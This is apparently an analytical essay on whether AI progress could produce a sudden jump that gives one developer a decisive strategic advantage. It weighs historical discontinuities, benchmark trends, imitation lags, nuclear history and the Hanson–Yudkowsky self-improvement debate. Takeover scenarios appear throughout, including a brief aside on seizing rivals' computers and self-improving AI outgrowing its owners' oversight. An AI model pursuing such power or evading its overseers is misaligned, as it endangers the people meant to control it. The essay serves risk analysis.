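Algorithmic efficiency is an input to AI, whereas the discontinuity survey covered performance. Neither of the survey's two AI trends contained a jump of ten years' worth of progress.

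AI Impacts measured progress in chess by the Elo rating of the best program each year from 1984 to 2018. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results against each other. Programs gained about 50 Elo points a year between 1985 and 2007, so a jump equal to ten years of progress would have required about 500 Elo points. A program with that advantage would be expected to take about 95% of the points in a match against the previous best program.

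On a chess rating list that kept hardware constant, Grace found that virtually all the progress after 2006 came in one step in 2008, with a new version of the program Rybka. The list that AI Impacts used switched to faster computers at about the same time, which added around 120 points to the average program. That is a little over two years of progress at 50 points a year. A step can therefore stand out on a chart and still be far below the survey's threshold.

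AI Impacts examined AlexNet, the 2012 program that won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. AlexNet's result was less than ten years ahead of the trend, whether measured by the share of images labelled wrongly, the logarithm of that share or its inverse. The computer scientist Yann LeCun wrote at the time that the whole field was "stunned", so an advance worth much less than a decade can evidently astonish specialists. The estimate is imprecise, though, because the earlier trend covered only two years of contests.

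### A broad index of AI capability

Current systems do many things, so one contest no longer summarises their ability well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be placed on the same scale.

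On this index, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024. That is a gain of about 3.3 points a year. OpenAI's o1-preview, which produced a long chain of reasoning before answering, reached 135.9 in September 2024. Using the survey's formula for a linear trend, the size of the jump is

(135.9 − 130.0) ÷ 3.3 − 0.2 ≈ 1.6 years.

The full version of o1 followed in December with a score of about 142. If both releases count as a single step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the jump is a little over three years.

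As with ships and bridges, the size of the advance depends on the earlier trend used for comparison. The rate of 3.3 points a year comes from a period of slow progress after GPT-4. Epoch AI's comparison, which covers more of the earlier record, implies a rate of about 8 points a year before April 2024. At that rate, o1-preview was about six months ahead of trend, and the two releases together were about a year ahead.

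The step also began a faster trend. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 figures, growth has averaged about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, roughly nine years ahead of the earlier trend of 3.3 points a year. Most of that lead built up over two years of faster progress, so looking only for jumps would miss it.

The index is itself biased towards smoothness because it pools many tests, so a system that suddenly became much better at one kind of work might move it only slightly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish broad abilities from the narrow ones that speed up AI research, and they accept that the narrow ones could improve without the others. A jump confined to AI research would be among the hardest to see in a general index, although it would be among the most important for a local takeoff.

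### Why single benchmarks leap

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions, rose much faster than the index. According to ARC Prize, which runs it, the best AI score was 0.5% when the test appeared in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July, which *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) describes as a roughly fourfold jump. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard set-up.

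Leaps like this happen partly because many tests give credit only for complete success. Suppose a puzzle takes 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time solves 0.5% of such puzzles. At 95% it solves 8%, at 97.5% it solves 28%, and at 98.75% it solves 53%. Each halving of the error rate may be an ordinary improvement, but three of them raise the score from almost nothing to more than half. These numbers are illustrative and don't measure ARC-AGI-3, but scores on any test that requires many correct steps will rise in a similar way.

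Benchmark scores also have a floor and a ceiling. Designers usually choose problems that current systems fail, so the first scores are near zero and don't reflect any earlier progress. Once systems can solve some of the problems, developers have an incentive to concentrate on the rest. The score then levels off near 100%, however much the systems continue to improve.

The software around a model can matter as much as the model itself. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 without the software features that OpenAI had designed for managing long tasks, and 99.9% with them on the same day.

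The years-of-progress method does not work well for a new benchmark, because it has no earlier rate of progress for comparison. Pooling many tests into an index solves this problem and averages out leaps that occur at different times. The index is the better measure of general ability for judging whether an advance is decisive, though a single benchmark can better show when systems become able to finish a particular kind of task.

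### What a year of progress means in AI

Measuring jumps in years of progress makes fast-moving fields look smooth. METR tracks the length of tasks that an AI system can complete half of the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In 2026 both the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic estimated that this length was doubling about every four months. At that pace, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, a factor of about a billion. For a ten-year jump, a system that could do one-hour tasks would need to go straight to tasks that would take one person about half a million working years.

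A large discontinuity, equal to 100 years' progress, would require 300 doublings, a 91-digit factor that exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. No AI system could produce a jump of that size on this measure, so the absence of one is not evidence about how lumpy AI is.

The table gives the improvement that a jump of each length would represent at four rates of progress.

| Rate of progress | 1.5 years | 10 years | 100 years |
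|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 1.03 times | 1.2 times | 7 times |
| 10% a year | 1.15 times | 2.6 times | 14,000 times |
| Doubling every 8.4 months (training efficiency) | 4.4 times | 20,000 times | About 10⁴³ times |
| Doubling every four months (task length) | 23 times | 1 billion times | About 10⁹⁰ times |

In a field that improves by 2% a year, a product that is 20% better can count as a discontinuity. In AI, a system could handle tasks 23 times as long as its predecessor's and would not be close to counting as one in the survey. If the predecessor could do a day's work, the new system could do a month's, and that difference could decide whether a company needs people to supervise each stage of a research project.

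The survey's low rate of 100-year jumps in technologies such as bridges and ships therefore does not imply a low rate of 23-fold jumps in AI. The cost records may be a better comparison, since a typical yearly shock there equaled about one year of progress. If the same proportion held for task length, a good year would bring an extra factor of eight. The proportion is far from certain to hold at such a fast pace, but those records included some quickly improving technologies, such as transistors and DNA sequencing.

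A jump could also speed up the research that follows it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point on the Capabilities Index has recently raised the productivity of AI research by about 9%. At that rate, a six-point step like the one to o1-preview would raise it by about two thirds. They calculate that the effect would have to be at least 15% per point for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computation. The 9% estimate is rough, and they think the effect has been growing.

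Task length is also an imperfect measure of power. A system that can do a month's work in one field may still fail at short tasks in another. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so outsiders might find it hard to detect a jump beyond that point. The advantage to the developer would depend on how long other developers took to match it.

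## How long innovators have kept a lead

Economists have found that rivals usually take one to four years to copy an advance in an ordinary commercial product or find something just as good. The United States and the Soviet Union matched most of each other's main weapons about as quickly.

### How soon rivals learn of a product and copy it

In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield used data from 100 American firms to estimate how quickly rivals learned about their new technology. Rivals generally knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Detailed information about how the new product or process worked generally leaked out within about a year.

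A firm can know how a product works without being able to make it. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield describes a 1981 study in which he, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner measured the cost and time of legal imitation. They chose 48 new products more or less at random from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States. Competitors had already imitated 34 of them, and the innovating firms estimated the cost and time of imitating the other 14.

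On average, an imitator spent 65% as much money as the innovator and took 70% as long to get from the start of research to the first sale. But for about half the products, the imitator took either less than 40% as long as the innovator or longer than the innovator. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original innovation, often because the innovator had practical know-how that was not in any patent.

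Combining these figures with the leakage times suggests how long a typical lead might last. Suppose a company spends two years on research, decides to develop a product and launches it three years later. A rival hears of the decision after 15 months, starts work at once and needs three and a half years, which is 70% of the time the company took. The rival's product goes on sale 21 months after the original. If the rival had learned of the product only at its launch, it would have been three and a half years behind.

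Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen (2021), in *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System*, used a 2014 survey that asked companies in Flanders similar questions. On average, important R&D decisions reached competitors after about 15 months, and imitations appeared 19 months after the original went on sale. These averages are rough, because only 82 companies answered the question about when decisions leaked and 97 the question about when imitations appeared. They also leave out innovations that nobody copied. Of the 423 companies in the main sample, only 46% reported any imitation in the previous ten years, though some of the others may have made nothing worth copying.

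Competitors took much longer to arrive a century ago. In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) measured the time between a product's commercial introduction and the arrival of competitors for 46 major product innovations. The gap averaged almost 33 years around 1900 but only 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. They attribute most of the fall to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, and some of it to the growth of markets. Part of the 33 years probably reflects a lack of interest rather than a lack of ability, since a competitor may stay out of a small market that it could easily enter.

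It is less clear that copying has continued to speed up. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012) concludes that competitors imitate or replace new products sooner than they used to. But despite the internet, information took about as long to leak in Flanders in 2014 as it had in the United States thirty years earlier.

Ideas spread faster when their owners publish them. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to measure how long ideas took to spread between American firms, and found a typical lag of 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. The transformer, one of the largest known advances in AI, is an extreme case. It accounts for most of the measured gain in the efficiency of language models, but it gave its inventors at Google hardly any lead. They published it in 2017, and OpenAI released a language model based on it the following year.

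### The share of the benefits that innovators keep

The economist William Nordhaus estimated how much of the benefit of new technology goes to the companies that introduce it. He derived equations linking innovators' profits to productivity growth and applied them to American businesses outside farming since the Second World War. Innovators captured about 2.2% of the total benefit, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, NBER's summary of his 2004 paper. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus 2005) added estimates for major industries and again concluded that the share was tiny.

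In his estimate, an innovator at first captures about 7% of the yearly benefit, and this share then shrinks by roughly 20% a year. If the benefit lasts indefinitely and people discount the future at a rate r, the innovator's share of the whole is

7% × r ÷ (r + 20%).

A discount rate of 9% gives 2.2%. At this rate of decline, the innovator's profit falls by half in about three years, close to the delay that Agarwal and Gort found for recent products.

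Nordhaus also used the technology boom of the late 1990s to illustrate how much investors can overestimate the share of the benefit that innovators will keep. In his example, productivity growth in the "new economy" suddenly rises from 5% to 15% a year. If companies could keep 90% of the benefit, their total value would rise by about $6 trillion, close to the actual increase for such companies between 1995 and 2000.

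An innovator can have a long lead even if it keeps only a small share of the benefit. Even at the start, before most rivals have caught up, the innovator keeps only 7% of the benefit, because customers gain from better products and lower prices. A team might keep much more if it used a powerful AI system itself instead of selling it, as Hanson's imaginary company UberTool planned to do.

A commercial advantage can also outlast the technical lead that created it. *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry* examined 34 categories of frequently purchased consumer goods. The first brand on the market tended to have a larger share than later ones, especially if it had gone a long time without competitors, and the second brand took more than two decades to eliminate that advantage. The comparison covers only brands that survived, so it overstates the pioneers' advantage. An advantage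 in sales also does not help a company overpower others.

### Strategic technologies

Governments seek weapons for power rather than profit, and they can spend far more than a company to catch up. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists the years different states acquired several strategic technologies. The table gives the first two states for each technology.

| Technology | First state | Second state | Lag in years |
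|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 1 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 1 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | Under 1 |
| Intercontinental missile in service | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 1 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 5 |

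The lags average about two years, but all six come from the same pair of rivals. Both were rich, determined and watching each other closely, so a leader with weaker rivals might stay ahead longer. The lags also depend on what counts as matching. The Soviet hydrogen bomb of 1953 used a less powerful design than the American one, and the Soviet Union did not test a comparable bomb until 1955.

Some military leads have lasted for decades. The United States had a stealth attack aircraft in service by 1983, and no other country had a stealth fighter in service until China did in 2017. Stealth helped the United States win air campaigns, but it did not let the country overpower all its rivals combined.

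### The American nuclear monopoly

The first nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosives, so they are the best test of whether a very large jump brings lasting dominance. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs had given Soviet scientists detailed plans, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed an American design. Using the bomb on Hiroshima had also shown everyone that such a weapon would work.

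The Americans expected to stay ahead for longer. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. A leader that underestimates its rivals may not realise how little time it has to use its advantage.

During the American nuclear monopoly, the Soviet Union kept control of eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The United States had only 9 bombs in the middle of 1946, 13 a year later and 50 in 1948. Bombers had to carry them past Soviet defences, and the Soviet army was much larger than the Western forces in Europe. The large American lead in explosive power for a given weight therefore did not produce an equally large lead in military power.

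The United States also chose not to use all the power it had. In 1946 it proposed international control of nuclear technology, and the Soviet Union refused. In the following years, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and others argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it did not accept international control. American leaders did not do so, and nobody knows whether such a threat would have worked. The American nuclear monopoly is therefore good evidence that a very large jump does not always bring lasting dominance, but weaker evidence that it cannot.

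### Independent discovery

Rivals sometimes make the same advance at about the same time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently, including calculus and the telephone. The sociologist Robert Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber later studied 264 cases. Of these, 179 had two independent discoverers (people or teams), 51 had three, 17 had four and the rest had five or more.

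Many of these "simultaneous" discoveries were made years apart. Merton reported that the discoveries came within a year of each other in about 20% of cases, and ten years or more apart in 34%. In a fast-moving field, a rival that finds the same idea ten years later does not stop the first team from getting ahead.

A list of multiple discoveries also can't show how common they are, because it omits everything that only one person found. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price addressed this in 1963 by imagining 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. The number of hands that land on an apple follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, so the chance of exactly k hands is

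e⁻¹ ÷ k!

On average, 184 apples have two people reaching for them, 61 have three and 15 have four, which is close to Merton and Barber's counts. But another 368 have only one person reaching for them, and 368 have none. So 58% of the discoveries made in this model have a single discoverer.

Merton thought that many discoveries made only once would have been made again if other scientists had not stopped work when they read about them. A secret discovery would not stop rivals, so the historical record may understate how soon they would make it too.

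The legal scholar Mark Lemley went further in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012), concluding that almost all significant new technologies came from two or more teams working independently at about the same time. Inventions made by only one person often came from an accident or a failed experiment. This supports Hanson's case, because a deliberate effort to improve AI is more like the inventions that several teams made independently.

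### Whether crowded fields leave room to run ahead

Crowding shortens the gap between the first discovery and the second. Suppose n equally able teams are looking for the same idea, each would need T years on average, and each is equally likely to find it at any moment. Once one team succeeds, the average wait for the next is

T ÷ (n − 1).

If T is five years, the average lead is five years with two teams, six months with 11 and about five weeks with 51.

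Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who has debated Yudkowsky on this subject, makes a similar argument. He expects many people to work on anything obviously valuable, so they find the easy improvements early and progress is smooth. But it is hard to decide which people to count. Flight was a fairly crowded field in 1903 if it includes balloons and airships, but not many people were trying to build a powered aeroplane. AI could likewise be crowded as a whole while only one team pursues the method that turns out to matter most.

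Christiano answers that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, and that in a large field other people notice and invest in it before it takes the lead, as they did with digital computers and early cars. He accepts that a project that reveals nothing for a long time can seem to appear suddenly, but he thinks such projects matter less as a field grows.

Expensive experiments can also lengthen a lead by reducing the number of teams able to compete. Some methods, including the transformer, show most of their advantage only at large scale, so n should count only teams that can afford to test them at that scale. If four developers can afford this and each would need two years, the average lead is eight months, regardless of how many people work on AI elsewhere.

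### Secrecy, patents and scarce equipment

Much of the commercial evidence concerns products that companies sold openly. Rivals could buy them, take them apart and hire the people who made them. If a team uses an advance only within its own organisation, rivals have fewer of these ways to learn about it.

Discoveries in cryptography, like many in AI, are mathematical ideas that need no factory. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found a way to encrypt messages without the two parties first sharing a secret key. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, who did not know of his work, published essentially the same method in 1977. Researchers at IBM knew by 1974 of a powerful way to attack codes, now called differential cryptanalysis, and kept it secret at the request of the US National Security Agency. Outside researchers did not publish it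 until about 1990. Secret leads of four and about sixteen years are therefore possible even when rivals need little equipment beyond a computer.

We can't tell from these examples how long secrets usually last, because they are famous for their surprising leads. Cryptography also had few academic researchers in the early 1970s. AI companies employ thousands of people who move between competitors, and they sell access to systems that rivals can test.

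Patents usually add little to a lead. In the 1981 study, competitors had imitated 60% of the successful patented innovations within four years. A patent raised the cost of imitation by an estimated median of 11%, but by about 30% for drugs. Mansfield reports that firms believed patents had delayed imitators by less than a few months for about half of the innovations, and by four years or more for about 15%. For some unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation quicker by forcing the innovator to reveal the secret.

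Scarce equipment can be a stronger barrier. In 2010 the Dutch company ASML shipped a prototype of its extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the most advanced computer chips. Fifteen years later the machine still had no commercial rival. Its basic principles were public, but it depends on specialised parts and skills that took many suppliers years to develop. An AI developer that fully understands a competitor's new method may still be unable to use it without enough of these chips.

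Governments can make that shortage worse for particular rivals, as the United States has done since 2022 by restricting sales of advanced chips to China. These restrictions could extend a lead over foreign competitors, but they don't hold back another American company with the same access to chips. They also give the excluded country a reason to make its own chips. The commercial record is therefore a better guide to leads between well-funded companies in one country than to leads between countries.

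### Short leads when progress is fast

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a short lead can be decisive if enough happens during it. He accepted Christiano's expectation that AI would bring something like the industrial revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, with no sudden jump. He claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the most powerful country could have defeated the entire world of thirty years earlier. Warships and aircraft, for example, became obsolete within a few decades. At the faster speed, thirty years of progress would take between four months and three years, so a lead of that length might be enough, and companies often have such leads today. He put the chance that one project could gain a decisive lead in this scenario at 30% or more.

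His conclusion depends on whether the lead stays the same length when progress speeds up. Suppose two developers are a year apart and AI then makes research ten times as fast. If both speed up on the same day, the follower covers the missing year of work in about five weeks, and the gap never exceeds one year of progress at the old rate. If each developer relies on its own AI, the leader speeds up a year before the follower does. When the follower speeds up, the leader is ahead by ten years of progress at the old rate, and it keeps that advantage as long as both continue at the same speed.

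Kokotajlo's argument is therefore much stronger if developers keep their best systems for their own research than if they sell them to everyone. This is another form of Hanson's 2014 point that feedback gives nobody a lead if it helps everyone equally. Kokotajlo later wrote that a key step in his original argument had an important flaw, and he offered a revised version.

Copying could also speed up. Rivals can use AI to reconstruct a method from a few hints, and a spy who steals the finished system wipes out a lead of months in one day. But a spy needs an opportunity, and a leader that expects to be ahead for only a few months has to protect its secrets only for that time.

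Leading AI developers currently score close together on public tests. On the Intelligence Index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI both scored 53 on 7 September 2026, and a new Anthropic model had reached 58 by the end of the month. Developers may have stronger unreleased systems, so the real gap could be larger or smaller.

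Even a software lead equal to many years of progress would take time to turn into power. A country that could have beaten the world of thirty years earlier had thirty years' worth of new ships, factories and trained soldiers as well as better designs. An AI developer four months ahead would have only those four months to build or seize the equivalent, unless it could win another way, perhaps by taking control of its rivals' computers.

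## What the base rates imply for a decisive AI advance

An AI developer four months ahead would have little time to turn better software into power, but one very large advance might put it much further ahead. A simple estimate of the chance that this leads to a decisive lead multiplies three probabilities:

The probability of a decisive AI advance in a given period is the probability that a very large jump happens in that period, times the probability that the jump is in a capability that confers power, times the probability that one team keeps that capability to itself for long enough.

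Each probability has to be conditional on the earlier features being present. Suppose that 5% of all advances are very large jumps, 5% confer power, and 5% stay with one team for long. If these features were independent, one advance in 8,000 would have all three. But perhaps half of very large jumps confer power because they are so large, and a tenth of those stay with one team for long. The chance would then be one in 400.

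### Counting by years or by records

The chance of a jump depends on what counts as one opportunity for it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about 3.5 years after GPT-4. At the AI Impacts survey's average rate of 0.001 large robust discontinuities a year, the chance of one in that period is about 0.35%. Such jumps also made up 1.4% of the survey's new records. If AI systems set about 25 new records on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index over the same period, the chance of at least one jump is

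1 − (1 − 0.014)²⁵ ≈ 30%.

Counting records instead of years raises the expected number of jumps a hundredfold, from 0.0035 to 0.35. The two rates give the same result for a technology that sets a new record about every 14 years, but AI systems set about seven a year on this index. The yearly rate doesn't account for how quickly AI developers work. The rate per record counts a minor update to a language model the same as a new longest bridge, and a company could double the count by releasing each improvement in two halves.

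Research effort is another possible unit. If AI receives 20 times as much research each year as a typical technology in the survey did, and jumps depend on research, the chance over 3.5 years is about 7%. Nobody has measured that ratio, so the 20 is only an example.

These figures are not forecasts. AI Impacts (2015) described its results as only a loose upper bound, and they cover only jumps equal to at least a century of progress at the previous pace. Even at the slow pace that followed GPT-4, a century of progress would be 330 points on the index, eight times the whole rise from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. When the largest AI projects cost about $100 million, a secret $1 trillion project would have been slightly less than four years ahead, given how fast the computation used in such projects was growing. Smaller jumps might be decisive in AI, but the survey gives no rate for them.

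The other two factors are even less certain. Of the ten events that Grace listed, nuclear weapons and the intercontinental missile most clearly increased a country's power, which suggests 20% for the second factor. Neither gave its owner a decisive lead, but two cases are too few to conclude that the chance is zero. One might instead use Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates a probability as (successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2). For no successes in two cases, it gives 25%.

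A jump in general AI ability would be more likely to confer power than a jump in the height of buildings, so the table also shows the result with 80% for the second factor. Every figure in the table uses 25% for the third factor.

| Chance that the jump confers power | Counting years (0.35%) | Counting research (7%) | Counting records (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.02% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 0.07% | 1.4% | 6% |

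The highest result is about 340 times the lowest, and the choice between years and records accounts for most of the difference. Someone could therefore use the same survey to support or reject Hanson's 2008 estimate of less than 1%. That estimate, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted, did not refer to a period of 3.5 years.

The timing of a jump matters too. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere judged that 24% of technologies had a big discontinuity at some point in their history. A commenter objected that the dispute about AI concerns a jump at the point when systems first reach roughly human-level intelligence. If a 24% chance were spread evenly over a century, the chance in any given five years would be about 1.2%. This objection is weaker if reaching human-level ability itself causes the jump.

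### Self-improvement and the choice of past cases

Yudkowsky has long argued that AI could cause such a jump by improving itself. Unlike a better steam engine, a better AI system might design its successor. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a "crossover", the point after which a system's own work drives most of its further improvement. If this makes AI different in kind, records of ships, patents and refineries may be the wrong evidence.

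Hanson replied that people have always used tools to make better tools. Programmers use software to write software, and organisations look for new ways to innovate, but both have proved hard to do well. In his 2014 reply to Bostrom, he compared superintelligence to industry, which needed thousands of inventions and thousands of people in thousands of places. Someone in the year 1000 who had heard that industry was coming and would involve iron and coal might have pictured a blacksmith forging an industry for himself. Hanson expects superintelligence to need many separate improvements too.

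In a podcast interview, *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023), Hanson said that companies are already a kind of superintelligence and improve only slowly. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to his March 2023 post, accepts that large organisations are somewhat superintelligent but argues that their behaviour is poor evidence about an AI system much more intelligent than any of them.

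The same reply includes an objection to using historical trends at all. It gives the example of a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York. To find out whether the bomb would cause human extinction, one would work out the effects of the explosion. Nobody would rule out sudden destruction because earlier changes in the world economy had taken decades. In the comments, Hanson answered that his critics appealed only to uncertainty and offered no other basis for estimating how fast AI would change. He also objected that they cited an AI system's extreme intelligence to explain why its owners would fail to stop its early growth, when the system would have that intelligence only after growing.

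Hanson's objection about early growth is logically valid, but owners could miss the growth for ordinary reasons. One commenter noted that developers lacked good measures of dangerous abilities and had no automatic way to stop training when a system acquired such an ability.

The bomb example shows that a well-understood mechanism can override a historical trend. Physicists can calculate what a bomb will destroy from the energy it releases, but nobody can yet calculate with similar confidence how much each improvement in AI will speed up the next. History is therefore still a reasonable starting point, though people can give some weight to the chance that it does not apply.

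That weight can matter more than the base rate itself. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that self-improving AI falls outside the historical pattern, and that in that case the chance of a decisive lead is 20%. If the historical estimate is 0.02%, the overall chance is

0.9 × 0.02% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2.0%.

If the historical estimate is 1.5%, the overall chance is about 3.4%. Counting years and counting records now give overall estimates that differ by less than a factor of two, a much smaller gap than before. Most of the estimate now comes from the 10% and the 20%, and the historical data can't supply either figure. Hanson's base rates are most persuasive to people who are already fairly sure that self-improving AI resembles earlier technologies.

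### General ability as a threshold

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* compares AI to a pile of uranium. Suppose each improvement in AI leads to k further improvements of the same size. One initial improvement then produces a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k).

The total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. When k reaches 1, the series has no limit. A small change in k, from 0.98 to 1.02, can turn modest feedback into continuing growth, even though nothing in the earlier record looked dramatic. Smooth progress while k is below 1 is weak evidence about what would happen if k rose above 1.

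Crossing the threshold does not necessarily make progress sudden. If k is 1.1 and each round of improvements takes six months, the gain per round doubles only about every three and a half years. The length of a round matters as much as k. In uranium, each round takes a tiny fraction of a second, while AI research can involve training runs of weeks or months. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a research gain of 9% per index point, and self-sustaining acceleration would require 15%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a rough k of 0.6, which is below the threshold.

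Another possible threshold is the breadth of a system's abilities. Yudkowsky argued that a better brain design explains much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees. According to Yudkowsky's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Hanson answered that the human advantage looked like a one-time gain from being able to accumulate culture. If Hanson is right, AI systems may not get a similar gain, since they can already learn from human culture.

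Readers of Hanson's 2017 reply to that essay argued about how general ability works. One pointed out that humans did not evolve separate mental modules for physics, chemistry and computer science, but do all three using capacities that evolved for other reasons. An AI system might also acquire these abilities together, with few useful products along the way. Another compared the mind to a toolbox, which has no special tool for building wardrobes but does have the hammer, saw and screwdriver a person needs to build a wardrobe. On this view, a system becomes more general with each tool that developers add, and may never reach a clear threshold.

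A system with many tools could still cross a threshold if the missing tools hold back the rest. Suppose research consists of tasks that researchers must do in sequence, and AI does some of them 100 times as fast as people.

| Share of the work that AI does | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

Automating the first half of the work would only double the speed of research, and automating the last tenth would increase it much more. Gradual automation gives outsiders a warning that AI is becoming useful for research, but the speed of research during that period can be a poor guide to its speed later. The final increase will be smaller if full automation still leaves other limits, such as the time needed to run experiments.

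### More research attempts

AI could also change how often researchers make large discoveries by letting them try more ideas. Under a Pareto distribution with a minimum value of 1, the expected number of finds worth more than V among n attempts is n × V^(−α). Setting that number to 1 gives the size of a typical largest find:

V = n^(1/α).

With 100 times as many attempts, the largest find becomes 100^(1/α) times as big. The table shows the results for the distributions used earlier. The lognormal row assumes an increase from 1,000 to 100,000 attempts.

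| Distribution | Size of the largest find | Its share of all progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 3 | 4.6 times as big | Falls to about a twentieth of what it was |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 22 times as big | Falls to about a fifth |
| Lognormal, σ = 2.46 | 18 times as big | Falls to about a fifth |
| Pareto, α = 0.7 | About 700 times as big | Stays about the same |

The largest find's share of progress matters because the other attempts also produce discoveries. At α = 3, total progress grows 100-fold while the largest find grows less than fivefold, so the largest find makes up a smaller share of the total. At α = 0.7, both grow at about the same rate, and one find still accounts for a large part of the total. The tail index appears to be above 3 for citations and below 1 for financial returns, so the evidence does not settle which row best describes research.

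In a Pareto distribution, making more attempts also doesn't increase the typical ratio between the largest find and the next largest. The median ratio is 1.26 when α is 3 and 2.7 when α is 0.7, regardless of the number of attempts. So if several developers all gain the same ability to try more ideas, the leader's best idea usually won't be proportionally further ahead of its rivals' best ideas than before.

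But if only one developer can make the extra attempts, and it makes 100 times as many as its only rival, it has a 99% chance of making the larger discovery. Its best discovery would typically be about five times as valuable as the rival's at α = 3, and about 700 times as valuable at α = 0.7. Extra research attempts are therefore most dangerous when a developer keeps its best research system to itself.

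An idea counts as an attempt only when somebody tests it. Cunningham's *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* compares innovation to searching a landscape for the best spot. If each spot's value is an independent random draw, intelligence can't help in choosing where to look. Even a clever plant breeder who selects the best plants from each crop is limited by the number and speed of the trials. But if the landscape has a regular structure, as in protein folding, a clever searcher can learn from earlier results and predict which distant spots are promising.

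AI research probably has some structure, since experienced researchers choose better experiments than beginners, but it also needs tests that use a lot of computing power. Suppose AI proposes 100 times as many ideas while the computing power for tests stays the same. If nobody can predict which ideas will work, the number of effective attempts does not change. If AI can rank the ideas perfectly and developers test only the best one in each hundred, the effect is the same as testing them all. The gain should lie between these extremes. It should be smaller for methods whose advantages appear only at large scale, because those advantages do not show up in small trial runs.

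### A decisive lead without a large jump

The product of three probabilities covers only leads that begin with a very large jump. Suppose two developers' systems can start out doing tasks of the same length, and one developer doubles that length every four months while the other doubles it every five. The leader's systems can do tasks 3.5 times as long as the rival's after three years and eight times as long after five, without any jump in the leader's trend. If steady growth like this can produce a decisive lead, the probability that it does has to be added to the product.

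Even if the chance of a decisive lead in a gradual takeoff were much lower than Kokotajlo's 30%, it would exceed most of the results in the first table. If a gradual takeoff is 80% likely and leads to a decisive lead in 5% of cases, it contributes 4 percentage points to the risk, compared with 0.02 percentage points from the lowest estimate for jumps. For anyone who accepts such figures, the size distribution of innovations is evidence only about the risk from jumps, which is the smaller part of the total.

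Hanson's best answer is that competitors would copy the leader's improvements long before its advantage became overwhelming. In the example, the leader is a little over seven months ahead after three years, and rivals have copied ordinary products in about a year or two. The lead could keep growing if the leader's methods stayed secret or its rivals could not get enough chips. So evidence about leaks, theft and access to computing power matters more for this route than evidence about the size of innovations.

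### How far AlphaGo Zero should change an estimate

AlphaGo Zero revived the debate about lumpiness because it made much earlier work unnecessary. It replaced the two neural networks of earlier AlphaGo versions with one, used no human games, and surpassed human play after three days of playing against itself. In *A big step for AI*, the computer scientist Singh counted it among the biggest advances in its field.

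Yudkowsky used AlphaGo Zero to make three points against Hanson. First, the program discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and got better. Second, a single laboratory built it without a large market of companies supplying specialised parts. Third, Go programs had gone from never threatening a professional to far surpassing one in about two years, although they did not redesign themselves. He accepted that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise alone, but argued that people had needed centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in days.

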